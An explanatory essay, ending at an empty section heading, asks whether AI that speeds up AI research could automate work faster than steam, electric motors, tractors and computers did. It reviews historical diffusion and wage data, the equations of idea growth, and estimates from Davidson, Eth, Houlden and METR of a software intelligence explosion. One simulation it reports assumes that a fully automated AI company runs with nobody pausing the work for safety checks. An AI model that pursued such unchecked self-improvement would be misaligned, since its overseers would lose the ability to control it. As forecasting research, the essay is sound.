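# Could AI that helps build better AI make automation faster than past technology shifts?

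## The question and the terms it needs

Automation means using machines for tasks that people used to do. Steam power, electricity and computers each took over a share of human work, and economies needed decades to absorb them. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be different, because AI systems now help build their successors. They write code, run experiments and help engineers design chips. The research and engineering that produce new AI models are called AI R&D. If every improvement in AI speeds up the next one, machines could take on human work much faster than before, and workers could have too little time to adjust.

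That worry depends on a series of steps: AI speeds up AI R&D, new models therefore gain capability faster, firms use those models to automate more tasks, and the people who did those tasks have to find other work.

How fast the chain runs depends on four separate speeds. Capability gain is the pace at which new models succeed at tasks that older ones failed. Hardware supply is the pace at which factories make chips and builders put up data centres to run them. Adoption is the pace at which firms and workers start using a technology once it exists, and it depends on budgets, regulators and managers' willingness to reorganise work. Labour adjustment is the pace at which workers, skills, wages and institutions adapt to a new pattern of work. It is often slow. Economists call it displacement when someone loses a job because the employer now gets the work done another way or elsewhere, and a displaced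 worker may need years to retrain or relocate.

Faster AI development may not make automation equally fast, because some of the speedup can be lost at every step, including inside the laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, points out that research output did not also rise eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, he estimates that the uplift (how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it) is above two, though some of his colleagues dispute this.

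AI capability can also grow in areas that do little for the wider economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic output. AI might improve quickly at optimising code, where a computer can easily check the answer, but improve much less at the work of a sales manager or a nurse. Algorithms would then improve at a rising rate while economic growth hardly changed.

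Firms do not necessarily use AI for everything it can do. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, calls the growth of AI's capabilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of its effects "impact takeoff". He guessed that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that firms would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, assuming that the AI does what its developers intend. The ten-year figure matters more for workers. He attributes the delay to the usual lags of new technology, resistance from workers and organisations that stand to lose, and caution about handing decisions to machines. He was not confident in this estimate, and said it could be wrong if a laboratory kept its best systems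 for its own research and then released far stronger ones all at once.

### How a model is made, and where gains come from

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. For a language model, developers collect an enormous body of text and code. The training program has the model predict the next fragment of text, measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this across trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on problems whose answers they can check. The computation a trained model needs to produce answers is called inference.

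A developer can get a better model by using better algorithms, more computation or better data. Training compute is the computation that goes into a model people will use, and it grows when developers spend more or when chips give more computation per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Their estimate covers only accuracy at predicting text, which is one kind of capability.

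Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, folds these gains into one quantity, "effective compute":

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient and the developer buys twice as much computation, effective compute rises fourfold. The formula leaves out data, and Davidson lists this omission among its limitations.

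Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. This experimental compute can far exceed the compute used for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs in 2024. So an AI system that proposes ideas ten times as fast may only lengthen the queue for the same machines. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the other inputs become, and experimental compute is a leading candidate. The speed of hardware supply has to be considered separately because new chips must be manufactured, while better software can spread through a company in days.

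### Feedback loop, acceleration, explosion

People often use three terms interchangeably. A feedback loop exists when better AI makes AI improve faster. The loop may be weak or strong, and Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have one. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human researchers, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. An intelligence explosion is very rapid, runaway growth in AI capability, and in formal models the term means growth without limit in finite time.

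An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can exist without the rest. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, and takes 12 months to build its first model. Every later model is an equal step up in capability. Each new model makes the staff 1.2 times as productive as the last one did, but each step needs more work than the one before because the easy ideas are used first.

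| Model | Months, no AI help, work grows 1.5× per step | Months, with AI help, work grows 1.5× per step | Months, with AI help, work grows 1.1× per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Third | 27 | 18.8 | 10.1 |
| Fourth | 40.5 | 23.4 | 9.2 |

In the middle case, the feedback loop cuts the time needed for the fourth model from 40 months to 23. Progress still slows down, because research gets harder faster than AI makes it easier. When the work grows only 1.1 times per step, the same AI help produces self-sustaining acceleration. If those rates never changed, the intervals would shrink so quickly that an endless series of models would fit into 12 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the formal sense.

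The loop would probably run into limits. If training and testing a model took at least three months, the laboratory could make at most four a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same limit in a mathematical model, where extra research effort cannot make the loop arbitrarily fast unless the development cycle itself gets shorter. A loop can also run out of improvements to make. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency. AI can double that efficiency once, but can't raise it further. They call such episodes "growth spurts".

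Their rough calibration, which compares the strength of the loop with the rate at which research gets harder, puts present-day AI in the middle column. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on a common capability index raised AI R&D productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. They also find signs that this figure is rising, but stress how uncertain both the data and the model are.

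The pace of AI progress cannot show whether the loop of AI helping to build better AI is self-amplifying. In Burtsev's model, money and talent can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak, and a self-amplifying loop may at first be too slow to notice.

Most people call this "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but the term has no settled meaning. In a note on the economics paper, two of its co-authors at METR distinguish several uses. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply the term to any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, who wrote Anthropic's account of the subject, mean fully autonomous development. Newspapers often follow them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for example, defines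 RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. Two people can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether RSI has begun. Full autonomy and self-sustaining acceleration are also distinct, because a laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if ideas became scarce enough.

### Two measures of capability

We need a scale to say whether AI capability is growing "faster," and ordinary tests make a poor one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon reach the top of each benchmark (a standard set of test problems), researchers replace it with a harder one, and nobody can compare scores between the old benchmark and the new one.

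The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so a statistical procedure can estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on a common scale. The points have no natural unit, and a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. "Twice as fast" on this scale means gaining twice as many points per year. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate. METR also warned, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement.

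METR's time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. According to Second Thoughts, the original tasks ranged from small software steps of 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

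A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured that model's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success, but 27 minutes for 80%. Later models have overtaken Opus 4.5. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% figure. A five-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do any five hours of a person's job, since most jobs include work unlike the test tasks. Both measures cover only capability, so adoption and employment need separate data.

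### From Good to Davidson

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His premises give a reason to expect a better machine, but they don't establish that an explosion would follow, because they leave open how much better the new machine would be and how long it would take to design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made those missing quantities the central problem and asked what return an AI system would get from reinvesting its intelligence in its own improvement. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear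 reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose behavior depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. With fewer than one, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to manage only because a small share of neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

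Davidson brought the question into growth economics in 2023. His model starts the loop with AI that can do only some tasks, rather than with Good's machine that already surpasses all human ability. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. Closing that gap would take about eight years by a simple calculation that leaves out AI's contribution to research. His full simulations, which included that contribution and also varied the other assumptions, gave a median of about three years, with an 80% range of roughly one to twelve. He acknowledges in his report for Open Philanthropy that the model ignores delays between developing an AI system and deploying it.

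### Where the disagreement lies

Some people expect the loop to compress decades of progress into years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate take only months. Others accept that the loop is real but expect scarce inputs, such as experimental compute, good data or human research judgement, to limit it. A third group, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", thinks adoption will set the pace of automation whatever happens in the laboratories.

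## How long earlier technologies took to change work

Steam power took about 80 years to markedly raise British productivity, and electric motors took about 40 years to do the same in American factories. AI would need shorter delays than these to make automation faster than past technology shifts did. Productivity here means output per worker or per hour of work. Economic historians also use total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, so it rises when a factory produces more with the same people and machines.

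### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to British productivity in each period up to 1910, using growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. The main step for steam engines was to multiply their share of national income by the growth in steam power per worker. Between 1850 and 1870, the share was 1.2% and steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, so the extra engines added about 0.06 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Crafts then added the gains from cheaper steam power and made similar estimates for railways.

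| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in British output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. It did not match water as a source of power until 1830, mainly because it was expensive. Watt's low-pressure engines burned a lot of coal, and one horsepower cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, before falling to £8 by 1870. High-pressure engines used much less coal, but they needed better boilers, and engineers could not fully explain why high pressure worked until the theory of heat advanced around 1850. An earlier version of Crafts's paper put the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose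 technology* (Crafts 2004), put the peak at about a hundred years.

### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories (David, 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). Their share passed 50% around 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

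Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had been designed for steam power. A typical plant had one steam engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole plant. Devine describes how owners at first bought an electric motor to turn the old shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually they gave every machine its own motor. Engineers could then remove the shafts, build lighter single-storey factories and place machines in the order the work required.

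Making full use of electric power meant building a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still worked. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give two further reasons why the change came when it did. Electricity prices fell substantially only after 1914–17. Industrial wages then rose sharply when mass immigration from Europe stopped, and after 1920 an hour of factory labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier.

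Once these conditions came together, change was fast. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David and Wright don't credit electricity alone, since the labour market changed at the same time. Still, most of the productivity gain during the 40-year delay came in the last ten years, so a long delay doesn't necessarily mean gradual change.

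### Tractors and farm employment

American farmers could buy petrol tractors in the 1900s, but only 3.6% of farms had one in 1920, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The share rose to 23% in 1940 and 81% in 1969. Economists have often blamed such slow adoption on poor access to credit, lack of information or resistance to change.

In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether those obstacles were needed to explain the spread of tractors. They built a model without them, in which farmers rent the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. Using historical prices, wages and tractor quality, the model closely matched how tractors actually spread. Tractor quality mattered because early models could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, and quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955.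 Farm wages also mattered, because a machine that saves labour is worth less when labour is cheap. Wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled in the 1940s, when tractors spread quickly. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% fewer tractors by the late 1950s.

Adoption can also look faster or slower depending on how it is measured. In 1940, fewer than a quarter of American farms had a tractor, but tractors supplied 65% of the pulling power on farms because large farms bought them first.

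Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year. That was equivalent to about 1.7 million workers, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Other machinery, higher crop yields and better-paid work in towns also reduced farm employment.

The decline of American farm work is a useful measure of how quickly labour adjusts. Manuelli and Seshadri report that the number of full-time-equivalent farm workers fell from 11.67 million in 1910 to 5.97 million in 1960, or 1.3% a year. Total hours of farm work barely changed until 1930, then fell 76% by 1970, or 3.5% a year. Farming's share of all American jobs fell from roughly 40% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. The share therefore shrank by about 3% a year, or 0.4 percentage points a year.

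If people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of them retire each year. An occupation can then shrink by 1.3% a year without anyone losing a job in mid-career, as long as few young people enter it. If it shrinks by 3.5% a year, some people have to leave before retirement age even if nobody new comes in.

### Computers

Businesses bought their first computers in the early 1950s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as the Solow paradox. Another economist, Paul David, explained it by comparing computers to electric motors, which did not raise productivity much until they were widely used in factories. Only about 10% of the world's firms used computers around 1990, so by that comparison it was too early to expect a large effect. American productivity growth did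 pick up in the second half of the 1990s.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts doubted that computers had been slow to raise productivity, and concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from them sooner. Using American estimates, he calculated that information and communications technology (computers, software and telecoms equipment) added 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1974–90, while steam never added more than 0.38. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts put that effect at a little under 0.2 points, which still leaves computers ahead. In 1996–2001 the technology's contribution rose to 1.79 points, out of total productivity growth of 2.43% a year.

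| Technology | Starting point | Wide use | Marked effect on productivity | Delay from start to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769 | Equal to water power in 1830 | 1850–70 | 80–100 years |
| Electric motors, US factories | 1883 | Half of factory power around 1919 | 1919–29 | About 40 years |
| Tractors, US farms | 1900s | Half of farm pulling power in the 1930s; half of farms in the early 1950s | 1940s | About 40 years |
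| Computers, US | Early 1950s | After 1990 | Visible in 1974–90, much larger in 1996–2001 | 25–45 years |

### Adoption across countries

A larger dataset gives a similar average for a different measure, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and reports an average of 45 years.

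Adoption lags can be estimated by comparing the curves of a technology's use over time in different countries. The curves have roughly the same shape, but some lie further to the right because the technology arrived later, and some lie lower because the country uses it less intensively even after it has arrived. The size of the shift to the right gives the adoption lag. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) estimates both the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. According to *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018), a blog post that summarises their findings, the average lag was 42 years. It was 130 years for mechanical spindles, which date from 1779, and 29 years for synthetic fibre, which dates from 1931.

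Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, found the same after adding more digital and energy technologies. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that lagging countries caught up with the leaders three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones. But Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries closed the gap in arrival times while falling further behind in how much they used each technology.

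These averages are a poor guide to how fast firms in a rich country will take up AI, because they mostly reflect how long inventions took to spread from one country to another. A better guide is the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one study of 21 innovations in which this took 15 years on average, and another of 265 innovations in which it usually took between 15 and 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years. Hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years, perhaps because farmers could plant the new seed in the same fields with the same equipment. AI software that runs on computers firms already own may also spread quickly for this reason, unless firms have to reorganise their work to benefit from it.

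### Engels' pause

Even when new technology spread slowly, wages could lag behind productivity for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that British wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) quotes Allen's figures, which show that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. The profit rate doubled. Allen's explanation is that new technology raised the demand for capital, so the owners of capital gained first, and wages caught up after those owners had reinvested their profits. From the middle of the century, wages grew in line with productivity.

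Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but disputes that the difference went to profits. He compares wages with the prices of the goods workers made, rather than the goods they bought. On that measure, wages grew about as fast as productivity, and labour's share of national income changed little. For example, if cloth becomes cheaper but bread does not, a weaver who spends most of his wage on bread is hardly better off, even though his wage buys more cloth. The mill owner's profit per worker need not rise either.

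If Allen is right, faster automation through AI could shift income from workers to owners for decades, whereas Crafts's account suggests that workers' living standards depend more on whether automation reaches the things they spend most on. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen sees a second such period in Britain and the United States after 1970, when average real wages were again flat and inequality rose.

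Steam is not the main cause of the wage pause in either account. Most of the pause had passed before steam contributed much to productivity, so an economy can go through decades of poor wage growth before its best-known technology has a large effect.

### Technologies that helped to improve themselves

Computing is the closest precedent for AI that helps to build better AI, because engineers have long used computers to design new chips and new computers. Steam had nothing similar to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as Crafts notes. His estimates allow a rough comparison. The productivity with which steam engines supplied power never grew faster than 3.5% a year in any of his periods. In the American industry that made computers and related equipment, productivity growth works out at about 19% a year in 1974–90 and 31% in 1996–2001. (These figures come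 from dividing the industry's contribution to national growth by its share of output.)

The industry sped up while it was using its own products. The figures cannot show how much of the acceleration came from using computers to design computers, because firms were also spending heavily on research and new chip factories.

The rest of the economy changed much less. Growth in American output per worker rose from 1.36% a year in 1974–90 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. The industry improving at 31% a year made up only 2.5% of output, and other industries still had to buy the equipment and learn to use it. A strong feedback loop in one industry can therefore have a modest effect on the rest of the economy.

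### What the comparison is worth

Four cases are too few to give a reliable average. All four are also technologies that succeeded, because researchers rarely study how a machine that few people bought affected productivity. The delays also depend on the dates chosen. Steam would look even slower if we counted from the Newcomen engines that pumped mines before Watt. In a longer paper on electricity and computers, David (1989) warned that the analogy between the two would have many limitations if taken literally.

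Judging roughly by these cases, AI would be much faster than its predecessors if it clearly raised national productivity within 10 or 15 years of its first wide commercial use, or if it reduced work in a sector as large as farming by well over 3.5% a year.

These earlier technologies also help identify which delays AI could shorten if it could do research. Steam power had to wait for better boilers and a theory of heat, and tractors for decades of engineering. People did all of that research, and the machines did little to speed it up. AI that could do this work would directly shorten such delays, which is the best reason to doubt that the historical record applies.

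Other delays had little to do with research. Factory owners kept their old shafts because the buildings still worked, and cheap labour slowed the spread of tractors in the early 1930s. If AI pushed wages down, firms would likewise have less reason to replace people. Rapid improvement can even discourage buyers. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, the expectation of better or cheaper tractors next year raises the cost of owning one bought today, because it will lose value quickly. Firms that rent AI by the month avoid most of that loss unless they rebuild their operations around one generation of AI.

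## Models of AI speeding up AI software research

AI research keeps speeding itself up only if better AI adds to research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists have an equation for this balance, and several groups have fitted it to AI software. Software here means algorithms, training methods, data, the tools around a model, and anything else that improves AI apart from more or better chips.

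### The growth of ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues start from it in their work on AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add to progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

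Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is zero, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, the same team improves it by a smaller percentage each year, and growth stays steady only if the team keeps expanding.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found falling research productivity in every area they studied, which means β is above zero in the equation. Their evidence covered computers, medicine and crop yields, according to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017). The best-known case is Moore's Law, where doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that research productivity for semiconductors fell by about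 6.8% a year.

This leaves open whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because the returns to research, r, can be well above 1 even in a field where ideas are getting much harder to find. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, so r was about 5. This ratio equals λ/β because L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β when progress is steady.

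### When AI supplies the labour

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

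Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, β is 0.83 and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With r at 0.7, β is 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. Small differences in r compound over successive doublings, as the table shows for the case where the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months needed for ten doublings |
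|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine months, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the process before then.

Progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a case where r = 0.7 and software takes one month to double the first time. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They estimate this is roughly as fast as recent AI progress from software, chips and spending combined.

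The table assumes that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If λ were 0.3, each doubling would take only 3% less time than the one before at an r of 1.2, and 9% more at an r of 0.7. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply the pace changes.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimating r requires knowing how fast algorithms improve, which is hard to observe. Researchers usually compare models from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, describes two ways to do this. One is to find newer models that match an older model's capability with less training compute. The other is to measure how much more capable newer models are than older ones trained with nearly the same compute.

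Most later work uses the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 works out slightly lower, at about 2.5 times a year. The estimates Eth and Davidson collected for other kinds of AI vary a lot.

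| Field | Time for training efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 (Epoch AI) | 9 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 (OpenAI) | 16 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Epoch AI) | 8 months |
| Translation (OpenAI) | 4–6 months |
| Go (OpenAI) | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game (OpenAI) | 25 days |

The translation and game figures come from rougher analyses of shorter periods. Eth and Davidson put most weight on language models because they are the most likely basis for automated research. They settled on about six months, partly because the eight-month figure leaves out gains made after the main training, such as those from giving a model tools or teaching it to reason at length.

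Two later estimates, both cited by Cunningham and colleagues, try to include those gains. Whitfill and others estimate 3.5 times a year, and Ho estimates 10 times a year. The gap is wide because outsiders know little about how much compute went into models released since 2024.

Researchers attribute to algorithms any gain in capability that growth in training compute cannot explain, much as economists calculate total factor productivity. This method works only if a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that found faster progress at large scale, about 2.5 times a year at the frontier against 1.5 times in small runs. Some new algorithms may therefore help only when a laboratory has more compute, and past rates would then overstate what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Another possible explanation,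 according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing, and might have found better ones for small runs if it had not been.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson's main evidence on r comes from an Epoch AI study of image recognition, which compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25 drawn from the same study and allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in β.

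For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, which they advise treating with particular caution. They then raise their overall estimate to allow for improvements after training and for new capabilities, each of which might double it. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4.

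The historical evidence has two weaknesses. The number of authors is a crude measure of research effort because it doesn't account for how good the researchers were. Compute for experiments also grew throughout the period, so some of the progress these studies credit to researchers may have come from more chips. Eth and Davidson accept that r might be significantly lower if the supply of chips stopped growing, though they expect AI researchers to find ways around part of the shortage.

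Epoch measured the compute needed to train a system, but the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a laboratory has. More efficient training does not directly add researchers. It lets the laboratory train a more capable model, so anyone applying Epoch's measurements to the loop has to judge how many extra copies of the old model that improvement is worth.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from Epoch's 1.4 and adjust it five times, setting out their judgements on these points one by one.

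| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models further after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new ideas on | 1.7 |
| Easier ideas run out before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

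The final value of 1.2 is only slightly above the threshold, and several of the adjustments are much larger than that margin. The first, for example, assumes that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Davidson and Houlden base this on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. If it were only as useful as doubling the number of researchers once, and the other adjustments stayed the same in proportion, r would be about 0.6. To allow for this uncertainty, they let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would speed up at first.

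### A simulation of full automation

Davidson and Houlden use this range to simulate what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's chips stay fixed and that no one slows the work to check its safety.

The simulation starts with a one-off speedup, because the new workforce is so much larger than the old one. Davidson and Houlden let this speedup vary from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Their sources included a survey, in which five researchers estimated that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, and a simple economic calculation, which gave 15 times for software progress. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier gains.

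Davidson and Houlden also assume that software can improve only so far, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Human learning from birth to age 30 takes the equivalent of about 10^24 calculations, and they suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28. That suggests room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then list reasons why the human brain falls short of the best possible learner, such as how little a person can read in a lifetime and how little of it is relevant to the job. Allowing wide margins, they estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten in total before reaching the limit. Training inputs, counting both compute and better algorithms, have recently risen about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They describe the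 limit as especially uncertain.

In the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. The results come from many runs, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

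For comparison, about three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from o3, an early reasoning model. Overall progress here includes gains from both software and compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of it has come from software, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

In a single run of their formula with every input at its median, software doubles every three months before automation and every 11 days just after it, an eightfold speedup. The doubling time shrinks by a further 14% over the next eight doublings, then r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. Three years of overall progress take about ten months. This result depends heavily on the initial speedup. If it were twofold, the same progress would take about 40 months.

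The feedback loop still matters a great deal in that run, mainly because it keeps progress from slowing. If the AI workforce made the same initial jump but never grew again, the progress made in those ten months would take about ten years, because ideas get harder to find. The loop roughly offsets that difficulty for several months but never produces runaway growth.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They also ran it with time set aside for training each new model, and with AI taking over research gradually, and the main results hardly changed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicts a faster explosion than they do, though their model gives roughly a 20% chance that events would move faster still. Erdil and Barnett, by contrast, doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

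### A test for AI that does only part of the research

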